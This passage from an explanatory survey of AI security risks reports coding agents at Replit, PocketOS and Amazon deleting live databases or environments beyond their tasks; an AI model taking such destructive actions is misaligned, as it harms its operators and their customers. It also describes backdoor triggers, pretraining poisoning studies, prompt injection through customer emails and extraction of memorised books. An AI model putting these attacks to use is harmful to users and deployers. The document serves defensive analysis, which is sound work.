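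Their solution is to record each attack's stage, the security objective it threatens, what the attacker must be able to do, the mechanism, and the layer at which a defence applies. They don't treat attack names as mutually exclusive. For example, a poisoned document can carry a prompt injection, which can make the model reveal its system prompt and then misuse a tool. Recording only one name and one stage for that attack would leave out most of the information needed to prevent it.

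### Hard cases

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Suppose the parcel company's provider unknowingly trains on poisoned text, and the model learns to approve any request that contains the phrase "amber lantern". The weakness enters with the data and becomes part of the weights during training. It does no harm until a customer types the phrase, perhaps a year later. Placing it at the prompting stage would be misleading, because a model without the backdoor would ignore the phrase.

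Backdoors can be mitigated at several stages, though none of the mitigations is certain to work. Standard tests are likely to miss a backdoor because they don't contain the trigger. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend selecting data carefully, testing during training, monitoring the model in use, and limiting what it can do. The parcel company can't inspect the provider's data, but its €200 refund limit applies to the request containing the trigger even if nobody knows the trigger exists.

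A jailbreak, an input that makes a model break its own safety rules, is harder to place because researchers disagree about its cause. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) treats jailbreaks as exploiting corner cases or false correlations in the logic a model has learned, which would place the flaw in training. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) assigns a universal jailbreak prompt to deployment and to the chat interface. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list jailbreaks under prompting and deny that poor alignment fully explains them, but they report that preference training can teach a model superficial patterns of refusal, which fail when someone rephrases the request.

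Separate labels resolve part of the disagreement. The weak refusals come from training, the prompt exposes them, and both the provider and the deployer can reduce the harm. The labels don't show how much of the blame belongs to each stage, but experiments could help with that. If the same jailbreak works under many companies' system prompts, the wording of one system prompt is unlikely to be the main cause. If it works on models from several providers, one provider's dataset is also an unlikely cause. Some adversarial suffixes (text that an attacker adds to the end of a request) do transfer between models. This points to a weakness in common training methods, or in language models generally, more than to one company's error.

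The choice of label affects how a company responds to a vulnerability. If the parcel company files jailbreaks under training, it may wait for its provider to fix them. If it files them under prompting, it may keep rewriting the system prompt when the model needs further training. In both cases, it would be safer to have something outside the model check the assistant's actions.

The last case involves no attacker. A customer asks what the company pays for a late parcel, and the assistant promises €50, although the company pays nothing. The attack-surface rule is little help because it starts from who could attack. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list hallucination, in which a model produces false statements, under prompting and inference. The false answer appears at that stage, but the error may have begun elsewhere. Google's entry for insecure model output, which allows for accidental triggers,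 attributes the risk to the model and puts the mitigation in checks on the output.

To find the cause, the company needs to see the context the model received. If it included an old help page offering €50, the error came from the company's documents. If it contained the correct rule and the model contradicted it, the error came from the model. If the search failed and the context contained no relevant passage, the model made up an answer, though the company could have instructed it to reply that it had no answer. The same false sentence could therefore arise at different stages, and the company could only guess which one from the customer's complaint alone. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise companies to log the retrieved documents and the model version as well as prompts and answers.

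### Maps by asset, component and attacker's step

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at Intel organise their map by asset, meaning something an attacker might want to read, change or withhold. The eight types are inputs, outputs, details about outputs (such as confidence scores), datasets, model parameters, training and design settings, validation or monitoring criteria, and validation or monitoring results. For each asset, an analyst asks which of nine capabilities an attacker could gain. Four involve reading the asset, four involve writing to it, and one is blocking access to it.

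The most useful of these for language models is "contribute", the ability to add to an asset without being able to read it. The customer who sent the refund email had full control over its text but couldn't see the system prompt or the help pages around it, so the customer could only contribute to the input as a whole. That still gave the customer some influence over the response, because outputs depend on inputs. The paper applies the same reasoning to training data. An attacker who controls one of two sources, and whose changes must get past human inspectors, can make limited changes to that source and none to the other, and so can contribute to the combined dataset.

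An asset map is better than a lifecycle map for working out which attacks a company's known weaknesses make possible. Once the parcel company has recorded that strangers can contribute to its inputs, it can check each newly published attack against that fact without analysing the whole system again. If a supplier discloses little, the company can assume that outsiders can contribute to the provider's training data, then work out what would follow for its assistant. Stages still matter, though, because a dataset's exposure changes between them. An attacker may be able to alter the dataset during collection, but training normally requires only read access. The finished product usually doesn't include the dataset, although attackers may recover parts that the model has memorised.

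Component maps help a team find the risks in the part of the system it maintains. Google's *SAIF Map*, the diagram behind the 15 risks, has four areas: data, infrastructure, model and application. One half covers model development and is mainly for organisations that train or fine-tune models. The other half covers the model's use in applications and is mainly for organisations that build products with one. An employee who maintains the parcel company's email software could start with input handling and skip most of the training half. With a lifecycle map, that employee would have to look through several stages, but could see more clearly when a decision is still easy to change.

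Attacker-sequence maps follow the steps of an attack. The best known is ATLAS, a public catalogue from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It groups attackers' techniques under tactics, which are the goals of each step, such as getting into a network or stealing data. According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, the May 2026 release has 16 tactics and roughly 101 techniques. Two of the tactics are specific to AI. One covers an attacker's access to a model, from sending queries to holding the weights, and the other covers preparation, such as training a substitute model to practise on. The catalogue is growing quickly. *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026), from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, reports that one project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, expanding the catalogue's coverage of agents and language models.

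One ATLAS case, which Foundjem and colleagues retell in eight steps, shows how the steps of an attack can build on each other. Microsoft's own security testers attacked a machine-learning service on Azure, the company's cloud platform. They read Microsoft's publications about its models, then used valid accounts to enter the internal network, where they found and copied the training data and the model file. They used these to build misleading inputs. They then gained access to the service through an exposed interface, tested the inputs and ran the attack.

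A lifecycle map could show the poorly protected training data and the exposed interface, but it would have no obvious place for the attackers' own steps of reading publications and building inputs. It also wouldn't show that the stolen files made the later steps possible. An attacker-sequence map is therefore better for predicting what an attacker might do next and deciding where to interrupt the attack. Here, stronger account controls might have stopped the attack before the testers reached any data.

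Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues object that this approach takes too much work. For every attack, a defender has to translate each step into the details of one product, which requires knowing every part of it. The parcel company doesn't know its provider's systems that well. ATLAS may also help more with planning than with daily defence. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) scored how well several frameworks cover the security of such systems. ATLAS averaged 1.73 on design and 1.53 on operation, which the paper attributes to ATLAS's emphasis on identifying threats at the design stage. ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks, so it would not include the false promise of €50.

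Foundjem and colleagues tried to combine several kinds of map by labeling each vulnerability with a lifecycle phase, a software layer and the piece of infrastructure that an attacker ultimately reaches. They say they chose the earliest phase at which someone can trigger the flaw. But they place BadNets, a well-known backdoor attack, at data preparation, when there is no trained model yet to respond to a trigger. The phase therefore marks where the flaw enters for BadNets but where it does harm for the universal jailbreak.

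The combined map also misdescribes two of the three vulnerabilities it cites by CVE number. Its descriptions don't match those in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's official record. Foundjem and colleagues give CVE-2023-45210 as an example of label flipping, in which an attacker changes the labels on training data. NVD's *CVE-2023-45210* (2023) instead describes a flaw in a web application called Pleasanter that let logged-in users see other people's temporary files. Foundjem and colleagues describe CVE-2024-3099 as HTTP request smuggling, an attack that exploits how web servers separate one request from the next. NVD's *CVE-2024-3099* (2024) instead describes a flaw in MLflow, a tool for managing models. An attacker could create a second model with the same name as an existing one, and a user might then load a poisoned model by mistake. Foundjem and colleagues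 describe this flaw correctly elsewhere in their paper.

The third number does match. NVD's *CVE-2025-32434* concerns unsafe loading of model files in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The combined map places this flaw at pre-training, which is reasonable as the earliest phase but incomplete, because developers also load model files when they fine-tune or deploy a model. A company that has never trained a model could conclude from that single mark that the flaw is its provider's problem and keep running a vulnerable version of PyTorch.

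## What can go wrong in business planning and design?

A plan can make a system vulnerable before anyone has collected data or chosen a model. The parcel company's plan lets strangers' emails reach an assistant that can pay refunds. Better training can make the assistant less likely to follow an instruction planted in an email, but only changing the plan removes the connection between email and payment. Five decisions at this stage matter most: whether the job needs AI, what the system must never do, which data it may see, what it may do without approval, and which supplier's model it uses.

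### Whether to use AI, and what to rule out

NCSC and CISA expect a company to be confident that AI is the best way to do a task before it considers how to design the system. Majumdar and colleagues also ask at inception whether AI is needed, and call its needless use "AI solutionism". For example, an ordinary web form can look up a customer's parcel in a database. The form can't follow instructions hidden in an email, so using it instead of a language model rules out prompt injection for that task. The company may still want a language model for complaints, because customers can word them however they like.

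Majumdar and colleagues also ask at inception who wants the project and why, whom it will affect, what new problems it might create nearby, and how adversaries might exploit it. They suggest imagining a system that works technically but fails commercially, ethically or socially. For example, the parcel assistant could settle claims in seconds and still lose money if word spread that it pays for any vase reported broken.

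The people commissioning a system should also state what they "absolutely cannot allow it to do". For the parcel company, the list might include paying twice for the same parcel, revealing another customer's address, and promising compensation the company doesn't offer. Engineers can then build a count of payments per parcel into the refund software and test for leaked addresses before launch.

A prohibition also needs something to enforce it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out an AI agent from Replit, a software development platform. The agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported from Lemkin's posts. A "code and action freeze" meant to prevent changes to live systems was in place at the time, but it evidently left the agent's access to the database intact.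 According to SaaStr, Replit's apps then used a single database for both testing and live customer data, so the access an agent needed for development also let it destroy real records.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV that such a deletion "should never be possible", and the company began separating the two databases automatically. Replit also recovered the data, according to a press interview quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Majumdar and colleagues want this kind of prohibition set at inception, when it would have been hard to reconcile with a shared database.

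### Data, approval and suppliers

A system can leak only the data it can reach. If the assistant's lookup tool returns any record the company holds, the company depends entirely on the model's behaviour to keep a neighbour's address from a customer. Limiting the tool to the logged-in customer's own parcels keeps the neighbour's address out of reach, however the customer words the request.

NCSC and CISA point out that sensitive data also makes a system more attractive to attackers. Companies that use an outside API should control what they send to it, for example by having users log in and confirm before they submit sensitive information. For the design stage, RAND recommends encrypting data in storage and in transit, restricting access by role, using digital signatures to detect tampering, and training staff to recognise attempts to trick them into giving up access. These controls mainly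 protect data from people who aren't authorised to see it. They do less to stop an assistant with authorised access from disclosing it, because software decrypts the data before the model receives it, and the model can then repeat one customer's address to another.

NCSC and CISA call for restrictions on the actions an AI component can trigger, with fail-safes outside the AI where necessary. Without such restrictions, an agent may be able to do whatever the credentials within its reach allow. This happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing. It ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by sending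 a command that deleted the storage volume holding the live database.

The agent found an API token, which works like a password, in an unrelated file and used it to authorise the command. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The Daily WTF quotes PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, as saying the company had no idea that the token also permitted deletions.

PocketOS rented its database from Railway, a hosting company. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, Abdelwahab confirmed that the token carried the widest access available and conceded that the process for creating tokens had not made it obvious which kind to choose. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

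Accounts of the damage differ. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Abdelwahab reports that Railway recovered all the data and that the backups had only appeared to be gone. The accounts may differ because they describe the incident at different times. In either case, PocketOS had left a powerful token where a coding agent could read it, and Railway had let a single API call delete a live database. If either company had decided differently, the outage would probably not have happened.

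PocketOS's agent, model and hosting came from three different suppliers. NCSC and CISA want companies to compare training a model, adapting an existing one and using one through an API, and to examine an outside provider's security before choosing it. If the parcel company uses a hosted model, its customers' messages go to the provider, and a breach at the provider could expose them. If it runs downloaded weights on its own servers, the messages stay in-house, but the model files could be malicious. The guidelines advise companies to treat outside model files as untrusted code, scan them and run them in isolation.

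The choice of supplier also affects availability, and the guidelines advise having an alternative ready for critical systems. They add that a simpler model may be easier to interpret than a large one. If the parcel company only wants to sort emails into complaints and questions, a small classifier with no tools would be enough, and a planted instruction could at worst make it put an email in the wrong category.

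### Threat modelling, step by step

Threat modelling is a structured search for ways a design could fail or be attacked. NCSC and CISA require it as part of risk management. Their guidelines say companies should consider what would happen to users, the organisation and wider society if someone compromised an AI component or it behaved unexpectedly, and should document their decisions. The guidelines don't specify a method. A common one has five steps, which the parcel company could carry out on a whiteboard.

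The team starts by listing assets, including the refund money, customers' addresses and the credentials the assistant's software uses. Anyone who holds those credentials can reach the other assets. Next, the team maps the data flows by drawing an arrow for each movement of data between people, programs and suppliers. Evoke Security (2025), a security company, puts this mapping first in its version of the exercise. The team then marks the trust boundaries that the arrows cross.

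At each crossing, the team names who could abuse it and asks what could go wrong there by accident. Finally, it chooses a control for each crossing or records that the company accepts the risk. Part of the result might look like this:

| Data flow | Trust boundary | Who could abuse it | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's email to the model | Outsider to company | Anyone with an email address | A person approves refunds that follow from an email |
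| Refund request to the payment software | Model to money | Anyone who influenced the context | Software checks the amount, earlier refunds and the tracking record |
| Parcel records to the customer | Company to outsider | A customer asking about someone else's parcel | The lookup tool returns only that customer's parcels |
| Assembled prompt to the provider | Company to supplier | The provider's staff, or someone who breaks in | Software removes details the model doesn't need |
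| Edited help page to the search index | Employee to assistant | A dishonest or careless employee | A second employee approves edits |

Several of the design-stage questions from Majumdar and colleagues can be applied to this diagram: how components might interact unexpectedly, what happens when the system operates outside its intended conditions, how someone could corrupt or intercept a data flow, and what risks third-party components bring. Other questions are about people, such as whether users will try to game the system or rely on it too much. A diagram won't show, for example, that support staff have stopped reading the refunds they approve. Majumdar and colleagues also want monitoring and control built into the design, because these are harder to add later.

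A threat model can only cover the connections its authors know about. A diagram of PocketOS's system would have needed an arrow from a forgotten file to Railway's delete command, and Crane's account suggests that nobody at PocketOS would have drawn it. Testing can find some of the connections that a threat model misses. RAND recommends regular penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, to check trust boundaries and access controls.

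### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, people and programs get only the access they need for their tasks. RAND's version for the design stage covers people's access to sensitive data, while NCSC and CISA apply the principle to a system's functions. Both are relevant to agents, which need access to data and functions.

Most of the token types Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, limiting it to an account, a project, or one environment within a project. A job such as changing web domains also calls for a limit on which commands the token can run. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorised to take.

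Least privilege helps less when a system needs all of its permissions. The parcel assistant needs to read complaints, look up parcels and pay refunds. Each of these permissions is fairly safe alone, but together they let the sender of an email influence a payment.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits such combinations. Meta intends the rule to apply "until robustness research allows us to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection". Until then, an agent may have no more than two of three properties within a session:

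- **A:** it "can process untrustworthy inputs"
- **B:** it "can have access to sensitive systems or private data"
- **C:** it "can change state or communicate externally"

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as by issuing a refund. A new session starts when the agent restarts with a fresh context. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should not operate autonomously and needs at least supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

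Meta gives the example of an agent that manages someone's inbox. A spam email contains hidden instructions (A), the agent gathers private messages (B), and it sends them to the attacker (C). Removing any one of these properties prevents this attack. The agent could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment without private data, or send messages to strangers only after a person has checked the draft. Meta describes the reduction in risk as deterministic because none of these restrictions depends on the model recognising the attack.

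The rule builds on the "lethal trifecta" that Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about prompt injection, described in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An attacker can steal data through an agent that combines three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Meta's rule adds changes of state, so it also covers attacks that damage or alter something. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the addition and called the rule the best practical advice available while there are no reliable defences.

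He based that judgement partly on *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, using attackers who could keep adjusting their attempts. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the originally reported success rates were near zero for the majority. Human attackers, recruited through a competition with 500 participants, defeated all 12.

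The parcel assistant breaks the rule because it reads strangers' emails, can reach addresses and payment software, and pays refunds of up to €200 without approval. The limit caps each loss but doesn't establish that a claim is genuine. The company could have a person approve each refund. It could also have ordinary software check the tracking record to confirm that the driver reported damage and that nobody has already received a refund. Whether the software check counts as reliable validation would depend on how hard the tracking record is to falsify.

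Willison later objected to Meta's diagram, which had labelled the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state as "safe". In the discussion of *New prompt injection papers*, he pointed out that this pair can do harm even without private data. A co-author of the rule replied that B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without B should be able to change only things that don't matter much, for instance inside a sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". The reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule depend heavily on what a company counts as sensitive.

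Human approval is another weak point. Evoke Security argues that it shifts the burden to users, an approach that has failed in the past, and that Meta's other options can limit what an agent can do. Meta acknowledges both problems. It gives the example of a user who confirms a warning without reading it, which can make a design fail even though it follows the rule. It also accepts that approval is poorly suited to some background tasks.

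Starting a new session may not remove the danger either. For example, the assistant might save a summary of a customer's email in the customer's file, and a new session with access to the refund tool might then read that file as trusted company data. Each session appears to have only two of the properties, but the summary may still contain the customer's hidden instruction. The company would have to treat the file as untrusted too.

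Meta presents the Rule of Two as a supplement to least privilege and does not claim that it prevents agents' mistakes or compensates for excessive privileges. One of its examples of a compliant design is a coding agent that processes only trusted data but can reach and change live systems. The published accounts of the PocketOS deletion mention no attacker. An agent could therefore follow the rule and still delete a live database by mistake.

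### Is poor planning a vulnerability or a management fault?

One objection to counting business design as a source of vulnerabilities is that a manager who gives an agent too much access has simply managed badly. Amazon took a similar position in February 2026. According to The Standard, the Financial Times had reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services let the company's Kiro coding tool make changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". This caused a 13-hour interruption in December 2025. Amazon blamed user error in the form of misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It also said the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions.

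Amazon is probably right that the access would have been dangerous without AI. It said in a statement quoted by Engadget that the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected". But an overly broad permission is a weakness in a system's configuration, whether a person or a program triggers it. Docker, a software company, goes further and calls it a structural decision to give an agent a human operator's permissions in a system that had relied on colleagues to question risky changes. Amazon's remedy included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, so the company treated the problem as more than one person's mistake.

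Human error and a design weakness can contribute to the same incident. In a later statement about separate problems on its shopping site, Amazon wrote that its systems had allowed a user error "to have broader impact than it should have". It said the cause was unrelated to AI.

The objection is still a good reason not to call every bad plan a vulnerability, including a plan for a product nobody wants. A problem can reasonably be called a vulnerability if someone can name the weakness, an event that could trigger it and a change that would remove it. "Management rushed the launch" fails this test, although it may explain how a weakness arose. "Any program that can read this file can delete the live database" passes, and an engineer can fix it before anyone decides who was to blame.

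## What can go wrong in data collection and training?

The parcel company can change its assistant's refund limit in an afternoon, but the provider may have to retrain the underlying model to change what it learned. Strangers, contractors and employees can influence what the model learns at different steps. The model can also learn something wrong from data supplied in good faith.

### Collecting the data

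Most pretraining text comes from the public web, so anyone who can publish there might get something into the training data. Providers often start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They extract the text, filter out pages they don't want and train on the rest.

Some datasets list links to images, which each developer downloads separately. LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images, works this way. If a website's domain expires and someone else buys it, later developers may receive different images from the ones the dataset's makers saw. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks, cites earlier research estimating that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M (roughly 40,000 images) this way would cost about $60.

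A provenance record shows where each item came from and what happened to it afterwards. If the record includes a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, developers can detect whether a picture has changed since the dataset's makers recorded it. The hash doesn't help if the picture was already harmful when they recorded it. Batzolis and colleagues add that attackers can tamper with the records to disguise poisoned data, and that very detailed records may reveal sensitive information about a provider's infrastructure.

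Attackers can also poison training data through public comment sections. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text. Of the pages that still carried one, 5.5% passed the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Multiplying the three figures gives the share of crawled pages that could carry a planted comment into the training set, about 0.13%. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of Dolma 3's documents.

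The filters rejected most pages for reasons other than the planted text, since pages with their original comments passed at a similar rate, 7.2%. These filters assess a page as a whole, by features such as its language and general quality, so one bad comment under a good article makes little difference. Removing duplicate documents didn't help either, probably because the articles around the comments were all different. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from the main text and comparing copies of a page over time to find additions.

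Their estimate covers one set of filters, and they posted nothing on real websites, some of which would have blocked automated comments. The first of the three figures may therefore be too high. They also found that text in automatically placed advertisements, one suspected route, never reached the training data because the crawler doesn't save it with the page.

Training data can cause errors even if nobody has tampered with it. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial systems that classified people's gender from photographs. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Standard face datasets at the time consisted mostly of images of lighter-skinned people. A language model can likewise make more errors with people whose writing differs from most of its training text. Reporting accuracy separately for each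 group reveals gaps hidden by the average, but only for the groups the testers thought to include.

The web also contains a growing amount of text written by models. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, trained a series of models, each largely on the output of the one before. Unusual content disappeared first, and later models produced repetitive nonsense. However, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that adding generated text to the original human text, instead of replacing it, stopped the decline. The danger therefore seems to come mainly from losing the human data. Provenance records can help a provider separate human text from generated text, although web pages seldom have labels showing that a model wrote them.

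### Labelling

Some training data needs labels. To train a program that sorts emails, the parcel company might pay people to mark each old email as a complaint or a question. These annotators are insiders, and a dishonest one could mark every complaint about one courier as a question. The program would then learn to keep those emails away from the complaints team. A filter that looks for suspicious text would find nothing, since the emails are genuine.

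Having two people label each email independently catches a careless annotator and usually a lone dishonest one, but it misses errors that both people make. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap and colleagues (2019) studied programs trained on tweets that annotators had marked as offensive or harmless. The programs were up to twice as likely to call a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Annotators marked fewer of these tweets as offensive when they were told the likely dialect, so two annotators who don't know the dialect could both wrongly mark the same tweet as offensive.

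### Pretraining: poisoning and backdoors

Pretraining teaches a model to predict whatever is in the data, true or false. If an unusual phrase is always followed by the same kind of text, the model can learn that connection as it learns any other pattern, creating a backdoor triggered by the phrase. Training on ordinary documents may do little to remove the backdoor, because the phrase rarely occurs in them. Other data poisoning has no trigger and shifts the opinions the model expresses or makes its output worse overall.

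Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, attacking a larger model would take more poisoned documents, because larger models train on more text. In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested the assumption in what was then the largest experiment of its kind. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

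The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. It also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of clean text. It ran each of the resulting 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team measured this with perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for random text. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the writing had visibly broken down. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

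The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was 0.00016%, or about one token in 620,000. The table shows the share for each model size and the number of documents of the same length that would make up 0.1% of the data.

| Weights in the model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
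|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The runs with half and double the clean text separate the effect of the amount of data from that of model size. In those runs too, the backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents. Its strength varied more across model sizes than readers might expect from the paper's title. In Anthropic's published charts, 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by roughly 400 to 500 in the larger ones.

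Souly and colleagues found the same dependence on the number of poisoned examples with a backdoor that switched a model from English to German. The pattern also held when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests containing a trigger, even as they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

The study has important limits. Gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, and the team measured it before any of the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. The largest model was small compared with leading commercial systems. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that bypass safety rules or produce vulnerable code. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the dataset at all, since anyone who could guarantee that one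 page was included could make that page longer.

### What the follow-up studies found

A 2026 follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour in fully trained agents. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent issue a command that would let an outsider run programs on the user's machine.

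The backdoor survived the clean training. In one version, the trigger was a company's name in a file path, which could easily appear in an innocent request. The largest agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the largest model's figure was only 10.5%. Poisoned and clean models scored almost the same on ordinary benchmarks after pretraining (58.5% and 58.3% at the largest size), so a test of general ability would not have revealed the backdoor.

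Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller doses with the rare string. The lowest was 2,500 short documents containing about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the earlier study. With that dose, the harmful command appeared for only 1.4% of requests, even with 32 attempts at each. That figure comes from a single training run, and a dose 20 times larger produced the command slightly less often, for 0.8% of requests. The 250-document result therefore may not apply to harmful actions by a finished agent. But the agents never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so the small dose probably had some effect.

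Graf and colleagues found a more reassuring result for poison without a trigger. They planted text that favoured one of two rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. After pretraining with 0.1% poison, their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean instructions, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. Fine-tuning also removed more of the bias from larger models than from smaller ones, whereas the agents' backdoors grew stronger with size, possibly because ordinary fine-tuning data often gives a model practice in answering questions impartially but rarely contains a trigger.

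The share of corrupted text in the training data affects how much a model's general performance suffers. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted different fractions of the training text and measured the resulting models' perplexity on clean text, which is higher when a model predicts the text less well. The relative increase in perplexity was approximately C × εᵃ, where ε is the corrupted fraction and C and a depend on the model's size and training length.

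Halder and colleagues proved that if the damage changed smoothly around the best clean model, the exponent a would normally be 2. Doubling the corrupted share would then quadruple the damage, and a very small share would do almost no damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. The researchers suggest this is because rare examples carry much of the useful information in language data, but this is still a hypothesis for real language models.

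Filters can catch poisoned text that looks strange, such as long runs of gibberish, but have trouble with poisoned text that reads like ordinary prose, which was also more effective in the agent experiments. Some providers have another model rewrite their training text. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to restrict what an agent may do, as the parcel company's refund limit does, and to check its commands before they run.

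### What models memorise

A model is especially likely to reproduce unusual text word for word if the text occurs many times in its training data. It can predict a common phrase like "thank you for your" from general knowledge of English, but it can only get better at predicting a customer's account number by storing the number in its weights. Each repetition during training strengthens the stored sequence.

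Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks* that when a sequence occurred ten times in the training data, models generated it about 1,000 times as often as a sequence that occurred once. Larger models also memorise more, according to earlier research summarised in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

To look for memorised text, researchers give a model the beginning of a known document and compare its continuation with the original. They may also generate large amounts of text and search it for matches. A match is good evidence of memorisation if the passage is long and distinctive. Failing to find a match is much weaker evidence that the text wasn't memorised, because a different prompt might have produced it.

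*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports attempts to extract 14 books from four commercial models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced the copyrighted books *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984* in full, almost word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced memorised text without a jailbreak. The sample was too small to rank the four models, all of which now have successors.

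Training a model not to recite books may leave the text in its weights. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on one author's work caused models to reproduce passages by unrelated authors. Three models from different providers had memorised much the same parts of the same books. About 61% of the recovered passages were missing from two web collections totalling more than 8 trillion tokens. However, 80 of the 81 test books appeared in Books3 or LibGen, two collections of pirated books. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the providers trained on complete copies. The search of the web collections required exact matches, so it would have missed slightly different copies.

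Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, reduces memorisation. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found that models trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text about a tenth as often. Exact matching misses passages that differ by a few words, and no form of deduplication protects a secret that appears only once. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, recovered hundreds of passages from OpenAI's GPT-2, some of which came from a single document.

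If the parcel company fine-tunes a model on old support replies, it should first remove customers' details. Software easily recognises phone numbers and postcodes, but it may miss a description such as "the yellow house behind the school". Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also list canary tests, in which developers put invented secrets in the training data and later check whether the model repeats them. A repeated canary shows that training retains such strings. Even if the model repeats none, a real secret could still be in the weights, especially if it appeared in the data more often than the canaries.

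### Fine-tuning: small datasets with large effects

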